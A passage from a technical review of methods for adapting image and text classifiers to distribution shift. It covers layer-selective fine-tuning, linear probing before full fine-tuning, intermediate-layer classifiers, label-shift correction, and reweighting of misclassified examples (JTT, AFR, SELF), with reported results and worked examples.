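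These arguments show that a solution exists in the right layer, but not that a small target set is enough to find it. Lee and colleagues address this gap with a theorem about two-layer networks without φ. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and half lie in new directions at right angles to it. The labelled examples cover all the new directions but only some of the source directions. A gradient step changes the first layer only along directions present in the fine-tuning examples, so the network's outputs in the missing source directions remain correct if v stays fixed. Changing v as well makes those outputs wrong. For example, when v moves from 1 to 1.2, a correct output of 3 becomes 3.6.

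With high probability, first-layer tuning reaches zero target loss in this setting, while full tuning has a positive loss at every point in training. The theorem establishes only that such a shift exists and does not quantify the loss from full tuning.

### The repeat with AdamW

For Camelyon17 and FMoW, Lee and colleagues first used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all parameters. They then repeated the experiments with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients and had worked better for vision transformers in earlier studies. They used AdamW for both source training and fine-tuning, so the two sets of experiments started from different models. They also added a larger transformer, ViT-L/14, for FMoW.

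| Tuned part | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, ViT-L/14, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| Every layer | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
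| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

The SGD results for Camelyon17, whose shift is close to an input shift, fit the theory well because tuning the embedding layer, which processes the raw image, worked best. But the AdamW model scored 96.2% before any tuning, higher than every tuned SGD model. Better source training raised accuracy more than choosing the right layer did, and it left little for fine-tuning to improve. Tuning the embedding layer was still best with AdamW, but only by 0.2 points over the last layer, so the AdamW results don't clearly favor the early layers.

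The strongest evidence for freezing layers comes from the smaller AdamW model on FMoW. Full tuning lowered its accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%, and tuning the first three blocks lowered it further, while tuning the last three raised it to 46.1%. The drops also reflect a bad choice of learning rate, which selection on held-out data should have prevented, since one of the available rates was small enough to leave the model almost unchanged. With ViT-L/14, full tuning scored highest, but its lead over tuning the last three blocks was within the spread between runs.

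The original claim that tuning one part of the network beats tuning all of it on every shift did not hold in this replication. Tuning the later blocks is still a good choice for FMoW, and freezing most of the network protected the smaller model from serious damage. The kind of shift suggests which layers to try first, but changing the optimiser or source model can remove the difference between those layers or make tuning the whole network as good as any other option.

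### Choosing the layers automatically

Trying every block requires one fine-tuning run per block. Lee and colleagues call this cross-validation, although it only means keeping the block that scores best on held-out target data. They compared it with two criteria that need only one run.

For each array of weights or biases, Auto-RGN computes the relative gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient divided by the length of the parameters. At each epoch, it rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each array's learning rate by its ratio, so arrays with relatively small gradients hardly change. Auto-SNR uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when the gradients from different examples point in the same direction. It freezes every array whose ratio falls below a threshold, which is another setting to tune.

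Auto-RGN matched or beat full tuning on all seven shifts in the first table. It fell short of cross-validation on six of them, including by 6.1 points on renamed labels and 4.0 on CelebA. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two spurious-correlation datasets, its mean accuracy was the same as with full tuning. Someone who knows that the problem is a spurious feature would do better to tune the last layer. Auto-SNR was less reliable, with only 17.3% accuracy on renamed labels, compared with 85.9% for full tuning.

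*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tests layer selection more strictly. An earlier version of the paper reported that a diagnostic could identify which three of a network's seven layer groups to correct. The best selection removed a net 22 of about 450 test errors. The new version tries all 35 possible selections on one trained model, using the same procedure. The selection that had removed 22 errors now removed 9, which suggests that much of the earlier gain was variation between runs. Layer choice still mattered, since the selection that the diagnostic ranked lowest added 13 to 20 errors. But beating full tuning by a few tenths of a point, or beating one arbitrary alternative, is weak evidence that a criterion has found the right layers.

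Another option is to make a small update across the whole network. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) studies tuning only the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift the activations inside each transformer block. It links the method's success more to how well the fine-tuning sample represents the full target distribution than to the size of the shift. With a few hundred examples, how they are sampled therefore matters as much as which parameters are tuned.

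An update can also change too few parameters. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tests networks that approximate the solutions of partial differential equations, which is regression rather than classification. With 1,000 target samples, tuning only the normalisation parameters and the output layer was no better than training a network from scratch. In one setting, full fine-tuning had an error of 0.0387, while an adapter that froze all the old weights and added 5% more parameters had an error of 0.0412. Both results are from a single draw of the data. They suggest that freezing most of the network increases error when the shift requires new features and there are enough labels to learn them.

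### Fitting the last layer before the rest

Full fine-tuning can damage good features when it starts with a poor last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens and proposes fitting the last layer first, with the features frozen, and then tuning the whole network. The first step is called linear probing, so the method is known as LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning).

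In a simple example of this problem, the correct output for an input (x₁, x₂) is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained network computes one feature, x₁ + x₂, and multiplies it by a last-layer weight v, so v = 2 would give the correct output for every input. All the fine-tuning examples have x₂ = 0.

With linear probing, v rises to 2 and the network is correct everywhere. If both layers are trained from v = 0 in very small gradient steps, the weight on x₁ inside the feature grows along with v. Training stops when their product is 2, with v at about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.60. The weight on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ was zero in every training example. An input of (0, 1) therefore gets 1.25 instead of 2, even though the network fits all its training examples. If v had started at 2, there would have been no error to correct and the feature would not have changed.

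Early stopping doesn't help in this example, because v never rises above 1.25. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for their more general linear setting. If the pretrained features are good enough and the starting last layer is poor, the error outside the directions covered by training stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning. The damage in Lee and colleagues' theorem also occurs because the last layer changes for all inputs while the features change only for those that resemble the fine-tuning examples.

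Kumar and colleagues gave pretrained networks a new last layer, fine-tuned them on between 20,000 and more than a million examples, and tested them on ten shifted datasets. In Living-17, for example, the "bear" class contained black bears and sloth bears in the training data and brown bears and polar bears in the shifted test data.

| Method | Average accuracy, same distribution | Average accuracy, shifted data |
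|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten shifted datasets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators tried to reproduce the original data closely. LP-FT was the best or about equal to the best on all ten. When Kumar and colleagues used labels from the shifted data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning's accuracy rose to 61.3%, still well below linear probing's 67.1%.

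On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. LP-FT moved both by about a twentieth as much, which supports the claim that starting from a good output layer limits changes to the features.

These experiments did not fine-tune on the shifted data, so they are only indirect evidence about adapting with a held-out set. The source model already has a trained last layer, which is a better starting point than a random one. The argument applies more directly if someone discards that layer, as deep feature reweighting does, and then tunes the rest of the network. It may also apply when the old layer is badly wrong for the target, as on Waterbirds. In both cases it makes sense to fit the last layer before unfreezing the others.

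The test closest to LP-FT in the study by Lee and colleagues is gradual unfreezing, which starts with the last layer and adds earlier ones during training. It scored below ordinary full fine-tuning on all seven shifts, by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA. Gradual unfreezing gives the earlier layers less time to train than LP-FT does, but the result suggests that the benefit Kumar and colleagues found may not carry over when the model starts with a trained last layer.

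### Classifiers on intermediate layers

A new classifier can use features from any layer, not only those that reach the last one. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, freeze the network, fit a separate linear classifier to the output of each earlier layer, and keep the one that scores best on validation data. All later layers can then be removed, which makes the classifier faster. Hameed and colleagues instead combine selected features from all layers.

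The comparison with DFR uses worst-group accuracy. Part of the balanced held-out data is used for fitting and the rest for choosing the layer and other settings. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several spurious features.

| Dataset | Share used for fitting | DFR | Best intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 54% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| MultiCelebA | 20% | 73.9% | 79.0% |

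The gain is small on Waterbirds and CelebA and clearer on MultiCelebA. Uselis and Oh also report results from fitting on all the held-out data, but in that case they chose the settings on the same examples, so those results are a less reliable guide to how the method would do in practice.

Gains were larger in two other experiments, but both results have caveats. With plenty of labelled target data, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the last layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10. Uselis and Oh chose the layer using the test set in this experiment because they wanted an upper bound. This favours the method with more layers to choose from, though it can hardly explain a gap of nearly 17 points. With vision transformers, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points.

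The other experiment used at most 3% of the balanced held-out data for fitting, and intermediate layers led by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. On Waterbirds, 3% is about 16 images, but the remaining 97%, more than 500 images, were available for choosing the layer. Someone with only 16 labels in total could not choose the layer this way.

Another option is to fit the classifier on the original, unbalanced training data and use the held-out labels only to choose the layer. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 79.4% with last-layer features to 87.1% with the best intermediate layer on Waterbirds, and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA. These are the largest reliable gains in the paper, but the accuracies are still lower than when the same method also uses held-out labels to fit the classifier.

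Uselis and Oh suggest that intermediate features change less between training and test data than last-layer features do. For each group, they compare the average distance between fitting and test examples with the average distance among the fitting examples. The two distances are similar in the intermediate layers but differ considerably for minority groups in the last layer. This fits the earlier finding that a network's final features for a memorised minority image differ from those for a new one. It also explains why intermediate layers help most when the classifier has to learn from the original training images.

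The best layer varies. On Waterbirds, the layer just before the usual one gave 94.0% with held-out labels, compared with 93.9% for the usual features. On CelebA, a layer further back was best when only training data were available for fitting. Since the features are frozen, trying another layer requires only another linear fit, which takes much less compute than another round of surgical fine-tuning.

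### Correcting only the outputs

The correction that takes the least computation does not change the network, only how its predicted probabilities become a decision. It suits prior shift, also called label shift, where the classes become more or less common but the examples within each class look the same as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of an outbreak, when a disease becomes more common and the same symptoms should therefore lead to a diagnosis more often.

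If the source model's probabilities are accurate, Bayes' theorem gives the correction exactly. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, write it as

new probability of y = old probability of y · (new share of y / old share of y) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same product over all classes, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 10% of patients had the disease in the source data and 40% have it now. The model gives one patient a 30% probability of being ill. The corrected score for "ill" is 0.3 · 0.4/0.1 = 1.2, and for "healthy" it is 0.7 · 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.467. Dividing 1.2 by the sum of the scores gives 72%, so correcting the outputs changes the diagnosis without changing the network.

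The new class shares can be estimated by counting held-out labels. If 80 of 200 randomly sampled patients are ill, the estimate is 40%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Two standard errors in either direction would put this patient's corrected probability between about 66% and 77%. One number is much easier to estimate than thousands of weights, so 200 labels are plenty here. But the sample has to be random, because a held-out set with equal groups, which is ideal for DFR, contains no information about how common each class is in the target.

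The class shares can also be estimated without target labels. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes two main approaches. One uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier mistakes each class for another. If a test flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it now flags 38% of everyone, then 40% of the patients must be ill. The other approach, expectation-maximisation, alternates between correcting the predictions with the current estimate of the shares and averaging the corrected predictions to get a better estimate. It depends on well-calibrated probabilities, meaning about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability should belong to the predicted class.

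When the probabilities are inaccurate or the shift is not purely a change in class shares, a user can fit the correction directly to labelled examples. *An Efficient Plugin Method for Metric Optimization of Black-Box Models* (Devic, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) proposes CWPlugin, which learns one weight per class. It needs only the model's predicted probabilities and the correct labels, so it works with a model available only through a paid service. The user chooses the metric to maximise, such as accuracy or the F-measure, which combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class.

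1. Choose one class as the reference.
2. For each other class k, keep only the labelled examples whose true class is k or the reference.
3. For many values of α between 0 and 1, predict k when α times its probability exceeds (1 − α) times the probability of the reference class. Keep the α with the best score.
4. Give class k the weight α/(1 − α), so that α = 0.8, for example, makes it count four times as much as the reference.
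5. For new inputs, multiply each probability by its class weight and predict the class with the largest product.

Searching one pair of classes at a time avoids trying every combination of weights. With five classes and steps of 0.1, a full grid would need about 100,000 evaluations, while the pairwise search needs around 40.

Devic and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census data and used CWPlugin to adapt it to Texas with 50 labels. The F-measure rose from 0.483 to 0.579, compared with 0.515 for a new model trained on the 50 labels alone. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 61.9%, so most of the benefit was a better balance between the classes. On tweets, adapting an existing sentiment model with 160 labels raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 56.3% and its F-measure from 0.367 to 0.504. A BERT language model fine-tuned on the same labels had an F-measure of 0.391, but it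 overtook CWPlugin at about 400 labels. Because the BERT model did not start from the existing sentiment model, this comparison doesn't show how many labels fine-tuning the existing model would need to outperform CWPlugin.

CWPlugin also helped under simulated label shift. With 100 labels on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the F-measure rose from 0.575 to 0.613. Devic and colleagues note that results can depend on the choice of reference class, especially if it has few examples, because every comparison uses that class.

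A correction that uses only the model's outputs cannot separate two examples that receive the same probabilities. In a two-class problem, class weights only move the threshold between the classes. Suppose a Waterbirds model gives a landbird on water a 70% probability of being a waterbird and a waterbird on land a 30% probability. Any threshold that classifies the landbird correctly misclassifies the waterbird. Fixing both requires access to the features, where information about the bird and the background may still be separate. The same limit applies when blur or noise makes different classes produce the same outputs.

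Heiser and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes in an unknown way. Knowing the new class shares is not enough, because the old probabilities may be wrong in different ways for different inputs. The renamed CIFAR-10 labels are an exception, since each old class corresponds to exactly one new class. A table of ten replacements would correct the outputs completely. Class weights would not, because they only make a class more or less likely to be predicted, without changing its label.

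## Giving more weight to misclassified and low-confidence examples

When correcting the outputs is not enough, the model itself has to change. Deep feature reweighting changes it using group labels, so someone has to identify the spurious feature and record its value for every held-out example. Giving more weight to examples that the original model gets wrong, or gets right with little confidence, avoids this work.

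### Errors as a substitute for group labels

A classifier that relies on the background mainly misclassifies birds whose background is misleading. Suppose a hypothetical held-out set has 950 birds on their usual background and 50 on the other one. A model that is right about 98% of the 950 and 60% of the 50 makes 19 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second, so birds on unusual backgrounds are 5% of the data but 51% of the errors. The errors only loosely match the group labels, though, because almost half of them are birds that were hard for some other reason, and they leave out the 30 birds on unusual backgrounds that the model got right.

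Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used errors in this way to train whole networks:

1. Train a first model on the source data with standard training, but only for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set E.
3. Train a second model on all the source data, repeating each example in E λ times per epoch.

The second model therefore minimises

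λ · Σ_{i in E} loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} loss(xᵢ, yᵢ)

and λ = 1 gives standard training again. The choice of T matters because a network eventually fits all its training examples, which would leave E empty. If T is too small, the first model has learned so little that its errors say nothing about groups. Liu and colleagues choose T and λ by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than with standard training, and average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. This closed 75% of the gap to group DRO.

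### Why the correct examples have to stay

Training on the misclassified examples alone, instead of just giving them more weight, can make the model much worse. In a two-class problem, the correct label for every misclassified example is the one the model did not predict, so the model can fix all its errors by reversing every prediction. If it was 90% accurate, it would then be 10% accurate. A linear last layer can easily do this by changing the sign of every weight and of the intercept. The training loss does not penalize this solution, because the examples that the model originally classified correctly are not in the training set.

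Keeping the correct examples in the loss penalizes reversing all the classifier's predictions to fix its errors. If each correct example has a weight of 1 and each error a weight of m, then at 90% accuracy, reversal lowers the weighted error rate only when m is more than 9. Even then, there may be a better solution than reversal. If the features describe both the bird and the background, a new layer can fit the errors by relying more on the bird, while most of the correct examples stay correct.

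Limiting how far the weights move also helps. If θ₀ is the vector of original last-layer weights, the reversed layer −θ₀ is 2‖θ₀‖ away, and a short run with a small learning rate can't get that far. A penalty of λ‖θ − θ₀‖² would add 4λ‖θ₀‖² to the loss at −θ₀. Both methods favour small changes that correct some errors over large changes that correct all of them.

### Automatic feature reweighting

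*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) combines all three safeguards in automatic feature reweighting (AFR), a method for retraining the last layer. AFR uses the first model's predictions on held-out data. Because the first model has not fitted that data, it can train for as long as usual.

1. Set aside a random 20% of the source data and train the network on the other 80% with standard training.
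2. For each example i in the 20%, record pᵢ, the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
3. Compute the weight

   μᵢ = β(yᵢ) · exp(−γpᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) · exp(−γpⱼ)

   where β(y) is one divided by the number of examples in class y.
4. Starting from the original last layer φ̂, find the layer φ that minimises

   Σᵢ μᵢ · loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; φ) + λ‖φ − φ̂‖²

The weights add up to 1 and stay the same throughout step 4. γ determines how quickly the weight falls as confidence in the correct label rises. At γ = 0, the weight depends only on the class factor β. At γ = 4, an example with p = 0 has about 55 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 1. The penalty limits how much the layer can change to fit the heavily weighted examples, which protects accuracy on the rest.

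Qiu and colleagues also shorten any gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1. On Waterbirds, they take 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, so the last layer's parameters can move a total distance of at most 5.

The fitting data come from the source distribution and need no group labels. However, the choice of γ and λ and of the stopping epoch depends on worst-group accuracy, for which Qiu and colleagues use a validation set with group labels. The ranges they search differ greatly between datasets:

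| Dataset | Values of γ | Values of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33, from 4 to 20 | 5, from 0 to 0.4 |
| CelebA | 10, from 1 to 3 | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 |
| MultiNLI | 10, from 100 to 100,000 | 26, from 0 to 50 |
| CivilComments | 6, from 0 to 10 | 0 only |

The MultiNLI values are extreme. At γ = 100, lowering p by 0.1 multiplies an example's weight by about 22,000, so nearly all the weight goes to the few examples the model got most wrong. The much larger values of λ may be meant to compensate for this.

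Trying many settings takes little time because the features stay fixed. AFR added an average of 6% to standard training time, while Just Train Twice roughly tripled it. A λ value for Just Train Twice may not carry over from one paper to the other, because Qiu and colleagues divide each sum in the loss by its number of examples. In their version, λ = 1 gives the misclassified examples half of the total weight, however few there are.

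The results for AFR are averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Worst group: standard | Worst group: Just Train Twice | Worst group: AFR | Mean: standard | Mean: AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 90.4% | 97.3% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 73.4% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 68.7% | 92.6% | 89.8% |
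| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 52.3% | 56.0% | 95.3% | 70.1% |

The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in scans from two sources, and the source is the spurious feature. AFR makes the classifier far more accurate on the worst group, but it raises the mean error rate from 4.7% to 29.9%, which a hospital might not accept.

On Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments, AFR comes within 2.5 points of the worst-group accuracy of deep feature reweighting without fitting to any group labels. Its lead over the next-best method that trains without group labels is significant at the usual 5% level only on Waterbirds, where the paper reports a p-value of 0.022, compared with 0.07 on MultiNLI and 0.10 on the X-rays.

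AFR does little harm when there is no known spurious feature to correct. Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. On Camelyon17, it rose by 2.1 points on one set of hospital images and fell by 1.2 points on another.

### How the weights spread over the groups

On Waterbirds, γ = 4.4 gives each group a fairly similar share of the total weight. The shares for γ = 0 follow from the training counts:

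| Group | Share of training images | Weight at γ = 0 | Weight at γ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 47.5% | 23% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 2.5% | 15% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 2.5% | 31% |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 47.5% | 31% |

The class factor alone gives the two classes equal weight, but birds on their usual background still dominate each class. The exponential factor does most of the balancing between groups.

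On CelebA, no value of γ balances the groups. The standard model does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, who outnumber the blond men about sixteen to one. A small γ gives blond men too little weight, while a larger one gives blond women so much that accuracy falls for people with other hair colours. When Qiu and colleagues used group labels to weight the four groups equally, worst-group accuracy reached 86%, compared with 82.0% for AFR.

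A better formula would not solve this problem, because any rule that uses only the original model's probabilities and the correct class must give the same weight to a blond man and a blond woman who received the same probabilities. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the weights that best balance the groups using only these inputs, and it also failed on CelebA. The weights it learned fell roughly exponentially as p rose, which supports AFR's formula as a good choice among rules with this limitation. Replacing exp(−γp) with (1 − p)^γ or p^(−γ) made little difference on Waterbirds, where the two alternatives gave 89.3% and 89.1%.

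### How sensitive the result is to γ

Qiu and colleagues describe AFR as robust to γ. With no penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was near its best at γ = 6 and stayed well above standard training for every value they tried, up to 30. On CelebA, it hardly changed with γ. But they still used group labels in these experiments to pick the best epoch. When they took exactly 100 steps, again with no penalty, the choice of γ mattered much more:

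| γ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |

On CelebA, all of these values of γ do much better than standard training, but the best is 20 points above the worst. On Waterbirds, γ = 1 gives no improvement. Using group labels to select the epoch evidently makes up for a poor γ, so the value of γ will probably matter when those labels aren't available.

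By comparison, removing one safeguard while still tuning the others lowers AFR's scores only slightly on the image datasets. AFR scored 90.1% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA without the penalty, and 89.9% and 80.0% without epoch selection. On MultiNLI, either change lowered the score from 73.4% to 71.1%.

### How many examples the weighted loss really uses

Uneven weights make a held-out set behave like a smaller one. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

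(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

which equals n if all n weights are equal and approaches 1 if one example has nearly all the weight.

Suppose a model classifies 450 of 500 examples correctly, with p = 0.95, and misclassifies the other 50, with p = 0.10. At γ = 4, without the class factor, each correct example has a weight of exp(−3.8) ≈ 0.0224 and each misclassified example has a weight of exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.670. The weights total about 10.1 for the correct examples and 33.5 for the misclassified ones, so the misclassified examples have 33.5/43.6, or about 77%, of the weight. The squared weights sum to about 22.7, so the effective sample size is 43.6²/22.7 ≈ 84.

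In the last column of the table below, the only change is that nine of the 450 examples have the wrong label, to which the model gives a probability of 0.05.

| γ | Weight on the 50 errors | Effective sample size | Weight on nine mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 21% | 444 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 38% | 269 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 77% | 84 | 15% |
| 8 | 99% | 51 | 21% |

Raising γ from 4 to 8 mostly removes the correct examples from the loss, which is close to training on the errors alone. Even at γ = 4, the correct examples don't prevent reversal by themselves. The 50 errors count for so much more than the 450 correct examples that reversing every prediction would lower the weighted logistic loss from about 1.78 to 0.77. With λ = 0.1, the penalty would outweigh this reduction if the original layer's length is more than about 1.6.

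The Waterbirds weights are concentrated too. The 20% of the training images that AFR sets aside contain only about 11 waterbirds on land. At γ = 4.4, these 11 images carry 31% of the weight. Even if the images within each group had equal weights, the effective sample size would be about 100 out of 959. Balancing the group weights doesn't make up for having so few examples of a group, and a different 11 images could lead to a noticeably different classifier.

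### Selective last-layer fine-tuning

Instead of reweighting every held-out example, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, choose a small number of them and discard the rest. Their method, selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), scores each held-out example, keeps the n with the highest scores and fine-tunes the last layer on them from its original weights, sampling the classes equally often. There are two main ways to compute the score:

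- **Misclassification** uses the loss of the original model on the correct label, so every held-out example needs a label before selection.
- **Disagreement** uses the difference between the predictions of the original model and a second version of it, so only the n selected examples need labels.

The second version can be a copy saved partway through the original training (early-stop disagreement) or the same model with some of the last layer's inputs randomly switched off (dropout disagreement).

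LaBonte and colleagues test n = 20, 100 and 500, using half of the usual validation set as the pool. They say that SELF can nearly match deep feature reweighting with less than 3% of the held-out class labels. That figure can't be right for Waterbirds, where the pool has 600 images and even 20 labels are 3.3%. It also leaves out the other half of the validation set, whose group labels they use to choose the settings. They report that SELF still works well with 1% of those group labels, which is 6 images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA.

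The table compares worst-group accuracies. Class-balanced retraining uses all the held-out examples and their class labels, and random selection chooses the n examples without using a score.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, misclassification | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
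| SELF, dropout disagreement | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting, their version | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Early-stop disagreement is the most reliable version of SELF, within about three points of deep feature reweighting on every dataset. Random selection does surprisingly well on CelebA, where it beats class-balanced retraining on the full pool by 6.5 points. This suggests that gentle fine-tuning from the old layer accounts for part of SELF's gain. But random selection's results on CelebA have a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. Misclassification SELF has a standard deviation of 6.1, so its 2.8-point lead over random selection could easily be due to chance.

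Misclassification SELF performs badly on CivilComments, even though 51% of the comments it selects are from the worst group (toxic comments that mention an identity). Early-stop disagreement selects only 24% from that group and scores 16 points higher. On CelebA, 2% of the examples that early-stop disagreement selects are blond men. Group balance among the selected examples therefore can't be the only thing that matters. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that misclassification selects the hardest or noisiest examples, while disagreement selects the most uncertain ones.

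LaBonte and colleagues also found that misclassification SELF hardly fitted the text examples it trained on, with an accuracy of 0.4% on CivilComments and 0.2% on MultiNLI. They conclude that a new last layer cannot fit these examples unless the features change. For CivilComments, this conclusion is wrong if the original model misclassified every selected comment, because the task has two classes and reversing the old last layer would fit all of them. A better explanation is that the fine-tuning moved the layer too little to reach that solution. They tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on other data, where a reversed classifier would do poorly.

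The argument for disagreement holds even if the early-stopped model is the less biased one. Suppose two models use the same features but weight them differently. The first gives the bird a weight of 0.4 and the background 0.6, and the second reverses these weights. In an image where the bird contributes 2 and the background 1 in the same direction, the outputs are 1.4 and 1.6, a difference of 0.2. If the background points the opposite way, the outputs are 0.2 and 0.8, a difference of 0.6. Swapping the models leaves both differences unchanged. LaBonte and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear last layers, assuming that the two models share their features and that the two weights have the same sum in both.

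On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy falls as the original training continues. An early-stopped model, such as the first model in Just Train Twice, is therefore less biased than the final one, so its errors identify minority-group examples less reliably.

### Wrong labels receive large weights

A confident model gives a wrong label a low probability, just as it does the correct label of a bird on a misleading background. A better model gives mislabelled examples a high loss more reliably. In the earlier example with 1,000 birds, the model made 39 errors, 20 of them on unusual backgrounds. If a random 10% of the labels are flipped, the error set grows to about 131 birds. About 96 of those are mislabelled, and only 18 are correctly labelled birds on unusual backgrounds.

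In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out that misclassification SELF makes this worse by keeping only the examples with the highest losses. Training the first model with a loss designed to resist label noise doesn't help either. Such a model avoids fitting the wrong labels, so its predictions still differ from them and the mislabeled examples still end up in the error set.

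Stromberg and colleagues propose correcting the labels before looking for misclassified examples. Each held-out example takes the majority label among its k nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, and any method that uses misclassified examples can then use the corrected labels. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and all 15 neighbours of an example belong to its true class, the chance that most of them have the wrong label is only about 0.4%. Noisier labels need a larger k. They report that this correction makes SELF and a related method much more accurate when labels are noisy.

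The correction assumes that examples of the same class lie close together, which may not hold for minority groups. If a network relies on backgrounds, its features for a waterbird on land may be closest to those for landbirds on land. The vote would then replace a correct label with a wrong one on the kind of example the method needs. With a few hundred held-out examples, a person could instead recheck the labels of those with the largest weights. In the 500-example case with nine wrong labels, this would mean rechecking 59 examples.

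Group labels can be wrong too. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) shows that these errors harm last-layer retraining, whether it balances the groups by discarding examples or by reweighting them. The paper's alternative, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), ignores group labels during training. It fits one last layer with a strong L1 penalty, then fits another with extra weight on the examples that the first misclassified. On several datasets, RAD outperformed methods that use group labels when only 5% of those labels were wrong. Error-based weights can therefore work better than group-based ones, depending partly on whether the class labels or the group labels are more accurate.

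### How large the weights should be in theory

AFR's class factor weights each class by the inverse of its frequency. Under simple assumptions and with unlimited data, this weighting equalizes the errors in two classes. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that a small held-out set requires a larger weight.

They analyse a linear last layer with a squared loss and two classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction. The number of features d and the number of examples n both grow, with the ratio δ = d/n constant and below 1. If the rare class has a share r of the examples, the two classes have equal error when each rare example has the weight

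ρ = (1 − r)/r + ((1 − r)/r − 1) · δ/(2r − δ)

relative to an example from the common class. Provided that more weight always helps the rare class and harms the common one, this ρ also gives the lowest possible error on the worse class.

For r = 0.2, the inverse-frequency weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. With five examples per feature, δ = 0.2 and the formula adds 3 · 0.2/(0.4 − 0.2) = 3, so the best weight is 7. This added term shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows, and it grows without bound as δ approaches 2r, which is 0.4 here. When δ is above 2r, the held-out set has too few rare examples for any weight to make the two errors equal, according to the formula.

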